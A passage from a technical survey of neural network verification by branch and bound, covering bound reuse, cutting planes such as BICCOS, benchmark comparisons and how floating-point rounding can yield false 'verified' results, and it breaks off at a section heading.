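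This doesn't rule out stopping a linear programming solver early, provided that it works on the dual. De Palma and colleagues include a time-limited baseline of this kind, using the commercial solver Gurobi and the dual simplex method. Such a method can be slow even with a strict limit. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues stopped dual simplex after 10 iterations and still needed 2.47 seconds per round of bounding, against 0.0028 seconds for their own procedure on a graphics processor. The average errors were similar, at 0.0007 and 0.00085. (Rounding inside a solver can also invalidate its answer, which a later section covers.)

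De Palma and colleagues use a different dual, in which neighbouring layers have separate copies of the variables they share and equations require the copies to agree. The weights on these equations can be positive or negative, because the difference between the two sides is zero whenever the copies agree. Setting all the weights to zero gives the same bounds as interval arithmetic, and another choice gives those of CROWN. Their verifier begins with a few optimisation steps per node and takes more when it estimates that tightening a bound will help more than another split.

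### Reusing bounds between nodes

Any descendant of a node may inherit anything that the verifier has proved about that node, including its intervals, bounding lines and lower bound. Copying these results from a child to its parent, or between siblings, is not safe.

In the example, the recomputed upper line for the second neuron in the child x ≥ 0 is 0.5x. At x = −1 this line equals −0.5, below the neuron's true output of 0, so it's not an upper bound in the sibling x ≤ 0 or at the root.

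The mistake doesn't always change the answer. If the verifier used this line in the sibling, it would get f(x) ≥ 0.1 − 0.5x, whose minimum for x ≤ 0 is 0.1. That happens to be correct. But suppose the margin also contained the term 0.5x, which the network could compute with a neuron that is always on. The margin at x = −1 would then be −0.4. With the copied line, the sibling's bound would be

0.1 − 0.5x + 0.5x = 0.1,

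and the verifier would prune a counterexample. A program that bounds many nodes at once could make this mistake through an indexing error, so it's worth testing with a margin for which the error changes the answer.

Any slopes and multipliers in their permitted ranges give a sound bound at any node, because they are not assertions about the inputs. A verifier can therefore start optimisation from values copied from a parent, a sibling or an unrelated node, as long as it computes the new bound with the new node's lines and constraints.

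De Palma and colleagues state that a child's lower bound is at least as tight as its parent's. This holds when the linear program is solved to optimality, but it can fail when the optimisation stops early. In the table above, the child's bound with β = 0 is −0.9, which is looser than the parent's bound of −0.15. Both bounds are valid for the child, so a verifier can keep the larger one.

Some deductions hold in more than one branch of the tree. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* describes how bounds computed under some splits can force the phase of other neurons. In the example, x ≤ 0 forces the second neuron off at every node that includes that split, but not elsewhere. Bunel and colleagues note that Reluplex and Planet also look for combinations of splits that leave no possible counterexample. Any node that includes all the splits in such a combination can then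 be pruned.

### Empty nodes

At the empty node of the two-neuron example, with z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, fixing the neurons gives the margin 0.6 − x. Adding the two split constraints with their multipliers gives

0.6 − x + β1x − β2(x − 0.5) = 0.6 + 0.5β2 + (β1 − 1 − β2)x.

Choosing β1 = 1 + β2 removes x and leaves 0.6 + 0.5β2, which grows without limit as β2 increases. Every one of these bounds is sound because the node contains no inputs. The verifier doesn't have to detect that the node is empty, because the bound is already 0.6 at β2 = 0 and it prunes the node in the usual way.

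The bound can likewise be raised without limit whenever a node's linear constraints contradict each other. Some non-negative combination of the constraints then implies that a positive number is at most zero, and multiplying that combination by larger numbers keeps raising the bound. In the example, adding x ≤ 0 and 0.5 − x ≤ 0 gives 0.5 ≤ 0.

Wang and colleagues point out that a few steps of gradient ascent may not detect every empty node, although missing one doesn't affect soundness.

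*Clip-and-Verify* includes a faster test for a single constraint. If the smallest value of g·x + h on the input box is positive, no input satisfies g·x + h ≤ 0 and the node is empty. Testing each constraint on the original box would miss the contradiction in the example, because x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5 each hold for some x in [−1, 1]. If the program first uses x ≤ 0 to shrink the box to [−1, 0], the smallest value of 0.5 − x is 0.5, and the test shows that the node is empty.

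When some neurons are still unstable, these tests apply to the relaxation, not the network itself. An empty relaxation proves that the node is empty. However, the relaxation of an empty node can still contain points, in which case the verifier may need more splits to detect the contradiction. Some tools store a proof of each contradiction for another program to check, as a later section explains.

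### Why fixing every neuron is not enough

Once every neuron is fixed, the network is linear on the node, and *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that such a node is easy to check. To settle all these nodes, and so guarantee that branch and bound finishes, a bounding method must not only be sound but also enforce the splits.

The leaf with z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 contains the inputs from 0 to 0.5. The margin is x + 0.1, so its true minimum there is 0.1. If the verifier ignores the splits and minimises over the whole region, it gets −0.9, at x = −1. It then can't prune the leaf and has no neurons left to split. Setting the multipliers to β1 = 1 and β2 = 0 cancels the x term and gives a bound of 0.1.

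Xu and colleagues prove that bound propagation without the split constraints is incomplete, using the margin ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with the two terms computed by separate neurons. This margin is always zero, but when one neuron is fixed on and the other off, the lower bound is −1. The node is empty, so they attribute the failure to the lack of a check for empty nodes. They also prove that the search becomes complete if a linear program detects every empty leaf.

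That condition is too weak. The leaf with z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 isn't empty, so it passes the check, but its bound remains −0.9. The published proof assumes that bound propagation finds the exact minimum on every non-empty leaf, but bound propagation minimises over the whole input region. The algorithm in the paper avoids this problem because its fallback does more than the theorem requires. When too many nodes remain open, it solves a linear program that includes the splits for each node, which gives a bound as well as an emptiness check.

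Enforcing the splits gives completeness. The tree has finitely many leaves because there are finitely many neurons to split. On a leaf with every neuron fixed, the linear program contains no relaxation, so its optimal value is the exact minimum of f. If this minimum is positive, the verifier prunes the leaf. If it is zero or negative, the solution is a real counterexample. If the program has no solution, the leaf is empty. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion for β-CROWN, because with no unstable neurons left, only the multipliers remain to be optimised. The bound is concave in the multipliers, so a suitable gradient method converges to the best value.

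If the exact minimum on a leaf is zero, a method that only converges toward the optimum can produce bounds that approach zero from below without ever deciding the query. An exact linear programming solver would find the input where f is zero, which is a counterexample under the definition used here. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues stops when its lower and upper bounds are within a chosen tolerance, so it may leave such a query undecided. It also stops when the list of open nodes reaches a memory limit.

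These questions rarely matter in practice because, according to Wang and colleagues, a search usually finishes or runs out of time before it has split every unstable neuron.

### The first speed measurements

β-CROWN became popular because it enforced the splits without a linear programming solver and could bound many nodes at once on a graphics processor. In 2021, Wang and colleagues tested it on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 queries for each and a limit of one hour per query. The table gives average times in seconds, with the share of queries that timed out in brackets.

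| Method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs (Bunel and colleagues) | 2,368 (36%) | 2,871 (49%) | 2,751 (39%) |
| Bound propagation without split constraints (Xu and colleagues) | 695 (17%) | 496 (9%) | 106 (1%) |
| Lagrangian decomposition (De Palma and colleagues) | 309 (7%) | 166 (4%) | 10.5 (0%) |
| β-CROWN, same splitting rule as the first two rows | 226 (6%) | 118 (3%) | 6.1 (0%) |
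| β-CROWN, splitting rule of De Palma and colleagues | 118 (3%) | 78 (2%) | 5.7 (0%) |

The splitting rule in the last row first uses quick scores to select a few candidate neurons. It then bounds both children of each candidate and picks the neuron whose worse child has the best bound.

Comparing the second and fourth rows comes closest to isolating the effect of the split constraints. On the deep network, the average number of branches fell from 2,455 to 205. On the base network, it rose from about 120,000 to 510,000, but the average time fell by two thirds. β-CROWN was evidently processing nodes much faster there, so the number of branches alone is weak evidence of how tight its bounds were.

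These figures reflect differences in hardware as well as in bounding method, because Wang and colleagues took most of the competing results from earlier publications. Xu and colleagues, for example, used a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, while the β-CROWN experiments ran on the newer RTX 3090.

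## Extra constraints across neurons and branches

Besides splitting, a verifier can tighten a bound by adding inequalities that link several neurons, or by turning what it proved at one node into an inequality for use at others. An inequality that links neurons usually holds for all values the network takes, as the linear bounds on a single neuron do. One taken from a pruned node may exclude some of those values, so it needs a different soundness argument.

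### What neuron-by-neuron relaxations miss

In the original two-neuron example,

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1, for x from −1 to 1,

both pre-activation intervals are exact, yet the best bound at the root is −0.15. Write y1 and y2 for the outputs of the two neurons. The triangle relaxation reaches −0.15 at x = 0, with y1 = 0 and y2 = 0.25. Each neuron's triangle allows its value, but no input produces both, because y2 = 0.25 requires x = 0.75, where y1 is 0.75. At each x a triangle permits a range of outputs, and the linear program can choose from the two ranges independently.

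ReLU never decreases, and x is larger than x − 0.5, so y1 ≥ y2 for every input. Adding this inequality gives f = y1 − y2 + 0.1 ≥ 0.1, which proves the property at the root.

Ferrari and colleagues note that every convex relaxation that treats ReLUs one at a time has this limitation, known as the single-neuron convex relaxation barrier. Choosing better slopes for these relaxations therefore can't remove it.

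### Inequalities over several neurons

MN-BaB, the verifier of Ferrari and colleagues, adds inequalities over the inputs and outputs of groups of ReLUs in the same layer. It includes each inequality in the backward pass with a multiplier γ ≥ 0, as β-CROWN does with splits. It must do this before the pass replaces the layer's outputs with linear bounds, because the inequality contains those outputs.

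In the example, y2 − y1 is never positive, so adding γ(y2 − y1) to the margin can't raise it:

f ≥ (1 − γ)(y1 − y2) + 0.1.

With γ = 1 the outputs cancel before the verifier has to choose any lines, and the bound is 0.1. Any γ from just above 0.6 up to 1 gives a positive bound if the slopes are well chosen. With γ = 2 the best bound is −0.65, which is loose but still sound.

For all this to be sound, the added inequality must hold for every input at which the verifier claims the bound. The proof of the ReLU lines only had to consider one number, z, but here the proof has to consider the neurons together. One way is to fix the coefficients and then compute the constant. To find the smallest d for which y2 − y1 ≤ d, look at each on/off pattern separately:

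| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs | Largest y2 − y1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | 0 |
| on | on | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | −0.5 |
| off | on | none | – |

The constant must be at least 0, the largest of these values. A program that used only the third row would add y2 − y1 ≤ −0.5 and report f ≥ 0.6, although the true minimum is 0.1.

Shmuel and Katz's partial multi-neuron relaxation computes constants in this way. It bounds the left-hand side for each on/off combination of the neurons and keeps the loosest constant, so a combination that no input produces can loosen the inequality but not invalidate it. Coefficients of −1, 0 or 1 on d neurons give 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 inequalities involving more than one neuron, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. The method therefore selects only two or three neurons, using a score adapted from a rule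 for choosing splits.

These inequalities depend on the pre-activation intervals, as the lines do, so an inequality derived from a child's intervals holds only at that child and its descendants.

Ferrari and colleagues tested the extra inequalities on 100 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 1/255. For one residual network, the inequalities raised the share of images proved robust without branching from 30% to 39%, but increased the average time from 0.4 to 13.2 seconds. With branching, they raised the share from 42% to 47% and cut the average time from 247 to 213 seconds. Better splitting rules, one of which used the new multipliers, raised the share to 55%. Attacks showed that at most 75% of the images could be robust. On a more heavily regularised network with the same architecture, the inequalities raised the share proved robust with branching by only two percentage points.

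Shmuel and Katz tested their method in Marabou on 344 robustness queries for digit classifiers. It settled 301, compared with 202 for Marabou with DeepPoly alone. Of the 99 additional answers, 65 came from a single network with leaky ReLUs. A variant that generates inequalities for nearly all neurons, rather than only some, settled just 94 queries because it took too long. But it did best on one network with products and softmax, where it settled all 36 queries and the partial method settled 29.

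### Cutting planes in the backward pass

A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality added to tighten a relaxation. GCP-CROWN extends bound propagation to handle cuts over any neurons in any layers. These cuts can also include the variables δ from the exact description of a ReLU, where δ is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. The relaxation lets each δ take any value from 0 to 1, subject to y ≤ uδ and y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

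A general cut has the form H·z + G·y + Q·δ ≤ d. GCP-CROWN subtracts the right side from the left, multiplies the difference by some γ ≥ 0, and adds the result to the margin. The terms in z and y change coefficients that the backward pass already carries, but the terms in δ need a new rule because the usual lines don't contain δ.

Suppose that an unstable neuron contributes −Cy + qδ to the bound, where C ≥ 0 and q comes from the cuts. Use the constraint y ≤ z − l(1 − δ) with weight π and y ≤ uδ with weight C − π. This gives

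−Cy + qδ ≥ −π(z − l) + (q − πl − (C − π)u)δ.

The δ term disappears if

π = (Cu − q)/(u − l).

Without a cut, q = 0 and the result is the usual upper line. A positive q lowers π, so the verifier subtracts less. If the formula gives a π outside the range from 0 to C, the verifier moves it to the nearest end. Some multiple of δ then remains, and since δ lies between 0 and 1, the verifier can replace this term with the smaller of its coefficient and zero. If y has a positive coefficient instead, the verifier uses the lower line αz and treats the δ term the same way.

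The original version of GCP-CROWN took its cuts from a mixed-integer solver, a program for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such cuts exclude fractional values of δ but keep every whole-number solution, so the relaxation still covers the network. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) reports that the solver is the bottleneck. On image classifiers with 5.4 million to more than 30 million parameters, the solver could not solve even the first linear program within 200 seconds, so it produced no cuts.

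### From a pruned node to a cut

Zhou, Brix and colleagues developed BICCOS, which derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search. When the verifier prunes a node, it has proved that no counterexample has that node's combination of on and off neurons. BICCOS expresses this as an inequality that it can add elsewhere in the search.

Let P be the set of neurons that the node fixes on, and N the set that it fixes off. For any on/off pattern, the number of these neurons that match the node is

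Σ δᵢ over P + Σ (1 − δᵢ) over N.

This equals |P| + |N| if every neuron matches, and is at most |P| + |N| − 1 otherwise. Requiring it to be at most |P| + |N| − 1 therefore forbids exactly this combination. Rearranging gives the cut

Σ δᵢ over P − Σ δᵢ over N ≤ |P| − 1.

If the pruned node fixes two neurons on, the cut is δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1. If it fixes both off, the cut is δ1 + δ2 ≥ 1.

Zhou, Brix and colleagues call a pruned node "infeasible", but it may contain many inputs. For example, change the weight on the second neuron to 2.1:

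g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2.1·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1, for x from −1 to 1.

At the node where the second neuron is on, the lower line x for the first neuron gives

g(x) ≥ x − 2.1(x − 0.5) + 0.1 = 1.15 − 1.1x.

The minimum is 0.05, at x = 1, so the verifier prunes the node and derives the cut δ2 ≤ 0. But in the real network, the second neuron is on for every x above 0.5.

With this cut at the root, the constraint y2 ≤ uδ2 forces y2 to zero, and the lower bound on g becomes 0.1. The true minimum is 0.05, so 0.1 isn't a sound bound on g over the input region, although the conclusion that g is positive is still correct.

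### Covering only the counterexamples

Without a cut like δ2 ≤ 0, the relaxation at a node must include every value the network takes there. With the cut, it only needs to include the values the network takes at counterexamples. This weaker condition is enough for a "verified" result to be correct, which can be proved by induction over the pruned nodes in the order the verifier pruned them.

The proof is by induction on the pruned nodes, and the first of these uses no cuts. Suppose none of the nodes pruned so far contains a counterexample. Any counterexample violates at least one split of each of these nodes, so its on/off pattern satisfies all the cuts derived from them. (A neuron with z = 0 can have either value of δ, but the neuron whose split is violated has a nonzero z, which determines its δ.) The relaxation at the next node therefore includes every counterexample in that node. If the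 lower bound there is positive, the node contains none and the verifier can prune it. The tree theorem then applies as before.

A verifier may use a cut only after it has proved the node that the cut came from. If it used each of two nodes' cuts to prune the other node, its reasoning would be circular and it would prove neither node.

Cuts also change what the bounds mean. A negative bound L is still valid for every input in the node, because f is at least L at any counterexample and positive everywhere else. A positive bound L proves only that f is positive, not that f is at least L. In the example, a user who read 0.1 as a guaranteed margin would overestimate the margin by a factor of two.

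Other methods rely on the same weaker requirement. Shmuel and Katz define a valid inequality as one that holds for every input in the region that violates the property. *Clip-and-Verify* discards inputs that a linear bound has already proved safe. In the original example, the root's bound with slope 1 is 0.75x − 0.15, which is positive for every x above 0.2. Any counterexample must therefore have x ≤ 0.2 and z2 ≤ −0.3. The verifier can treat the second neuron as off and obtain a bound of 0.1 at the root, even though z2 reaches 0.5 for other inputs.

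Zhou, Chavez and colleagues tested this kind of clipping on searches that split the input. On the ACAS Xu competition benchmark, their tighter procedure reduced the number of nodes from 7.2 million to 1.5 million and the total time from 281 to 169 seconds. On a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, it halved the number of nodes but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds.

A cut guaranteed to hold only at counterexamples to one property may be unsound for another. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) suggest reusing learned facts in later queries because they describe the network and its input region. This is true of facts derived from the region alone, but not of cuts from nodes pruned by a bound on the margin. If a verifier reused δ2 ≤ 0 from the example for the margin with weight 3, it would get a bound of 0.1 and report "verified",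 although that margin is −0.4 at x = 1. Reuse is safe if every counterexample to the new query is also a counterexample to the old one, for instance when the input region shrinks and nothing else changes.

### Strengthening a cut

In its original form, a cut is useless in the tree it came from. The path to any other leaf separates from the path to the pruned node at some split, so that leaf already fixes one of the cut's neurons the other way and satisfies the cut automatically. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut, since a cut with fewer neurons forbids more patterns:

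1. Score each split of the pruned node by how much the lower bound rose when the search introduced it.
2. Keep every split with a positive multiplier. Among the others, drop those with the lowest scores (the lower half, in the experiments).
3. Compute a new bound with only the remaining splits.
4. If the bound still proves the property, derive a cut from the remaining splits and add it to all open nodes.

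It also merges cuts where possible. For example, it derives δ1 ≤ 0 from δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1 and δ1 − δ2 ≤ 0, because together the two cuts rule out the first neuron being on, whether the second is on or off.

In the example with weight 2.1, suppose the search splits the first neuron, then splits the second in the child x ≥ 0. The leaf with both neurons on has a bound of 0.05, which gives the cut δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1. In the child x ≤ 0, where δ1 = 0, this cut has no effect. But the bound for "second neuron on" is 0.05 even without the first split, so BICCOS can shorten the cut to δ2 ≤ 0. If the verifier keeps the root's interval for z2, the child x ≤ 0 has a bound of −0.425. The shortened cut raises it to 0.1, so the verifier prunes the node.

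The new bound in step 3 justifies the shorter cut. The scores and multipliers only indicate which splits to try dropping. A multiplier of zero means the bound did not depend on the split's inequality, but it may still have depended on the exact line that the split gave the neuron. In the version with weight 3, at the leaf where the first neuron is on and the second is off, the multipliers 1 and 0 give a bound of 0.1, so the second split is a candidate for removal. Without that split, the node contains every x from 0 to 1, including the counterexamples from 0.8 to 1. Any sound bound is then at most −0.4, so BICCOS rejects the shorter cut.

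Zhou, Brix and colleagues make two other changes to obtain short cuts. Their search explores shallow nodes first, because these have fewer splits. Before the main search, it grows several small trees with different splits, shares the cuts among them, and then keeps only one.

Davis and Wu shorten cuts further. Before the search starts, their method fixes each unstable neuron on and then off, runs a quick bounding pass, and records which other neurons this forces. In the two-neuron example, turning the first neuron off forces the second off, so a cut that forbids "both off" can be shortened to forbid "first off". If these implications aren't enough, the method adds the cut's fixed neurons one at a time, starting with those that tightened the bounds most, and stops once the bounds rule out a counterexample. The neurons fixed up to that point form the shorter cut. Davis and Wu prove that this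 is sound if the bounding pass is sound.

### How one error reaches other branches

In an ordinary search, an unsound bound at one leaf can make the verifier miss counterexamples only in that leaf. The same is true if the verifier adds a cut that forbids only that leaf's pattern, but a shortened cut can also make it miss counterexamples in other leaves.

Suppose a bug in step 3 lets through the shorter cut in the example with weight 3. The cut is then δ1 ≤ 0, which forces the first neuron off everywhere. At the leaf with both neurons on, this contradicts the split, so the verifier prunes the leaf as empty and reports "verified". The leaf's own lines and intervals are correct, and without the cut its bound would have been negative. A programmer who followed the counterexample down the tree would arrive at this leaf and find no error in its bounds. The faulty calculation was at another node,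 which isn't in the final tree if the cut came from one of the small preliminary trees.

Fixed neurons are another possible source of error. All nodes share the same list of cuts, but each node has its own fixed values of δ. Zhou, Brix and colleagues point out that the original GCP-CROWN formulas don't allow for this and could give incorrect results. For example, at a node where the first neuron is on, δ1 = 1, so the cut δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1 holds for any value of δ3. A program that dropped δ1 from the cut would be left with δ3 ≥ 1, which wrongly forces the third neuron on. BICCOS extends the formulas to substitute the fixed value.

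### Measured gains

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues reran several methods on the same hardware in 2025. The table shows the percentage of images or queries that each method proved. The last column is the upper limit found by attacks.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN with solver cuts | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
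| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | – | 60.5 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | – | 69.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

Cuts helped most on the smaller networks, where solver cuts already provided much of the gain. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, BICCOS alone added 1 to 1.5 percentage points, and clipping on top of BICCOS added more than that.

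The BICCOS paper reported a larger gain on CNN-B-Adv, 54.5% against 47.5% for β-CROWN. The 54.5% comes from an automatic mode that can also use solver cuts. BICCOS's own cuts gave 52.0%, or 52.5% with the preliminary trees. On another CIFAR-10 network, CNN-A-Adv, the automatic mode reduced the average number of nodes from 63,810 to 9,903.

Davis and Wu added their method to two verifiers that already used cuts. In Marabou, where the baseline learned cuts from proofs of infeasibility, the method raised the number of properties proved from 99 to 124 on ACAS Xu and from 102 to 137 on digit classifiers. On a set of language-processing queries, proofs rose from 242 to 266, but counterexamples found fell from 596 to 575. In α,β-CROWN with BICCOS, the method gained one to four proofs on each of four benchmarks. On CNN-B-Adv, for example, proofs rose from 95 to 97 out of 200 queries, and the average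 number of nodes fell from 9,096 to 2,652.

The BICCOS baseline proved fewer cases in these tests than in those of Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, where 51.0% on CNN-B-Adv corresponds to 102 proofs. The attack limits match, so the images are probably the same, but the hardware and time limits differed. Davis and Wu's totals with the new method were still below the earlier totals for BICCOS alone on all four benchmarks. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that the method helps within one setup than that it sets a new record.

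## Rounding error in the verifier and in the deployed network

The proofs so far treat weights, bounds and outputs as real numbers, but the verifier and the deployed network both round nearly every result they compute. Rounding in the verifier can push the bound above the true minimum of f, the margin in exact arithmetic. Even if the bound is correct for f, the deployed network computes slightly different outputs and may still have a counterexample. More careful arithmetic in the verifier prevents an incorrect bound on f, but it doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network.

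### Rounding in a single sum

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits: 24 in single precision, the usual choice for neural networks, and 53 in double precision. After each operation, the computer normally rounds the exact result to the nearest number it can store. Between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵, single-precision numbers are 2 apart. The value 2²⁴ + 1 therefore lies halfway between two of them, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2²⁴. Adding from left to right,

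2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a standard model of these errors. If the result doesn't overflow, each operation multiplies the exact result by 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most u. The constant u is 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) in single precision and 2⁻⁵³ (about 10⁻¹⁶) in double. For a sum of n products wᵢhᵢ, such as the value entering a neuron before its bias, the error is at most

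((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · Σ|wᵢhᵢ|,

plus a tiny term for products close to zero. The first factor is roughly nu, or 0.00018 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 network in single precision. The error depends on the absolute values of the terms, so when large terms cancel it can be bigger than the result.

### How a bound ends up too high

Suppose the constant of a linear bound is −2²⁴ − 1 + 2²⁴ + 0.1. Its exact value is −0.9, but evaluating it from left to right in single precision gives 0.1. If the rest of the bound is zero, the verifier prunes the node without a valid proof.

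Few networks contain such large numbers, but smaller errors can occur throughout the calculation. For example, the upper line for a ReLU on the interval [−2, 1] is (z + 2)/3. A program that kept two decimal digits would store the slope as 0.33, and the line 0.33(z + 2) is 0.99 at z = 1, below the neuron's output of 1. The program can avoid this by choosing the intercept after rounding the slope. On an interval [l, u], the line sz + t is sound if t is at least −sl and at least u − su, because the line is then high enough at both ends. Here the two values are 0.66 and 0.67, so the line 0.33z + 0.67 is sound.

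Reading the query can introduce an error. The double-precision number nearest to 0.3 is slightly below 0.3, so a program that rounds an upper limit of 0.3 to the nearest double slightly shrinks the input region.

Any permitted slopes and multipliers give a sound bound, so a verifier can optimise them in fast, inexact arithmetic as long as it evaluates the final bound carefully.

### Solver tolerances

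A linear programming solver stops once its solution satisfies the constraints and optimality conditions to within a tolerance, which is 10⁻⁶ by default in Gurobi. If such a solver reports a minimum of 10⁻⁷, the true minimum may be negative. Because of the same tolerances, the solver may also report that a node is empty when its constraints have a solution.

A small violation can also cause a large error in the bound if the variable involved can take large values. Suppose the solver's multipliers should cancel a variable's coefficient but leave 10⁻⁷, which the solver treats as zero because it is within tolerance. The bound can then be wrong by up to 10⁻⁷ times the variable's largest absolute value.

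Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe Bounds in Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming*, note that floating-point solvers occasionally return wrong solutions even when all the coefficients and solution values are small integers. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, gave Gurobi a system of six equations in sines and cosines and compared its answer with that of IBEX, a solver whose intervals are guaranteed to contain a true solution. Three of Gurobi's six values lay outside the intervals, but the largest discrepancy was only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

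The yearly verification competition has its own rules on numerical tolerance, which the next section covers.

### Two early demonstrations

In the early 2020s, two groups showed that rounding errors could produce false "verified" answers. Both tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier by Tjeng and colleagues that translates a query into a mixed-integer linear program.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) look for queries with a minimum margin just above zero. They prove that such queries exist for any continuous network that classifies some input robustly but doesn't give every input the same label. The minimum margin over the region around an input changes continuously as the input moves. It is positive for some inputs and negative for others, so it takes every small positive value in between.

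To find these queries, they darkened an image until MIPVerify certified it as robust but rejected a version whose brightness factor was lower by less than 10⁻⁷. They then used the verifier to find an input with nearly the smallest margin in the region, and made tiny random changes to it, looking for an image that the network misclassified. They tested 32 handwritten-digit images and 32 CIFAR-10 images, each with five PyTorch implementations of convolution. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image inside a region that MIPVerify had certified as robust. These failures occurred with every implementation, and 32 of them occurred with the Winograd implementation, which had the largest rounding errors.

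Jia and Rinard chose images that lie almost exactly on the verifier's decision boundary, so the share of failures is a poor estimate of the failure rate on ordinary queries. The experiment also doesn't show whether MIPVerify's answers were wrong for the exact network or only for the networks as PyTorch ran them. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, proved 29 of the original 32 digit images robust but none of the darkened ones. Looser bounds don't reliably prevent false proofs, because Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN gave one.

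*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which the verifier was clearly at fault. The small test network contained a sum of the kind shown above, with numbers large enough to cause rounding errors in double precision. The sum was 1 both in exact arithmetic and in the deployed network, but the solver could add the terms in a different order and get 0. MIPVerify missed the counterexamples every time with each of three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK), across 500 random values of one weight and 17 sizes for the large numbers.

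They then added such a network to a digit classifier as a hidden switch that changed the predicted label when one corner pixel became slightly brighter. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images were misclassified or not robust, the same as for the original classifier. The correct figure was 100%, because this change was within the permitted range for every image.

As a defence, Zombori and colleagues randomly changed each weight by up to one part in a billion. This left the classifier's accuracy unchanged but disabled the switch about half the time. In a case where the switch still worked, MIPVerify now detected it for 98.3% of the images. The defence addresses this attack but doesn't make the solver's bounds rigorous.

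### Outward rounding

The most direct remedy is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. For addition this gives

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c rounded down, b + d rounded up],

and other operations work the same way. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 becomes the interval [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2], and subtracting 2²⁴ gives [0, 2], which contains the exact answer, 1. In the backward pass, a verifier can also store an interval for each coefficient. Alternatively, it can keep a single rounded coefficient and lower the constant by the largest possible rounding error times the largest absolute value of the variable.

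Outward rounding makes the bounds somewhat looser and often takes more time. PyRAT supports it on CPUs, where it has to keep switching the rounding mode. Its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which doesn't let a program choose the rounding direction.

Tsao and Talbot tested this on nine queries with known answers, with a five-minute limit on each. They switched off the attacks that verifiers normally run first. PyRAT with outward rounding settled one query. The GPU version gave answers on two more, but both were false proofs. α,β-CROWN also gave two false proofs on a CPU and one on a GPU. It had made no mistakes on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where it used attacks and a mixed-integer solver.

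These failures may not all be due to rounding. PyRAT's version with outward rounding timed out on the two queries that the other version got wrong, so the test doesn't show that outward rounding would have corrected them. A programming error could also have caused the wrong answers.

Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, rounds outward on a graphics processor. It uses interval arithmetic to narrow the range of every variable, working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the condition that the property fails, and then splits the input box if necessary. JET gave no wrong answers on the nine queries, but it settled only two, both by finding a counterexample.

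### Rigorous bounds from approximate solutions

A verifier doesn't need an exact linear programming solver to get a rigorous bound. It can take approximate multipliers from an ordinary solver and use them in a formula that is valid for any multipliers. Suppose the program minimises c·x subject to p ≤ Ax ≤ q, with every variable between known finite limits. For any vector λ, let r = c − Aᵀλ. Then

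c·x = λ·(Ax) + r·x.

The verifier bounds each term on the right separately, taking the smaller of λᵢpᵢ and λᵢqᵢ for each constraint and the smallest value of rⱼxⱼ for each variable. It gets a sound bound by adding these values with outward rounding and accounting for the rounding error in r. The bound would be tight with exact optimal multipliers and exact arithmetic, provided the constraints include the variable limits that the solver uses.

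For the child x ≥ 0 in the two-neuron example, the linear program minimises 0.75x − 0.15, and the best multiplier on the split is 0.75. If the solver returns 0.7499, r is 0.0001. Since x is at least −1, the rigorous bound is then −0.1501 instead of −0.15. β-CROWN's formula gives the same value because it also minimises the remaining x term over the input box.

Neumaier and Shcherbina say the extra processing takes little computation, provided that every variable has rigorous limits of reasonable size. In neural network verification, the input box and the pre-activation intervals supply these limits, but the verifier has to compute those intervals rigorously too. Very wide intervals make the correction large.

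Mistakes in the formula itself can be hard to notice. Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues, in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, found sign errors in formulas published in 2004. On one small test problem with a true minimum of −18,000, the printed procedure gave an invalid lower bound of about −3,023, while the corrected version gave about −18,963. According to the review, nobody had reported the errors, although more than 30 publications cite the original paper. The reviewers found the errors only because their own branch-and-bound program was producing contradictory results.

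### Exact arithmetic and safety margins

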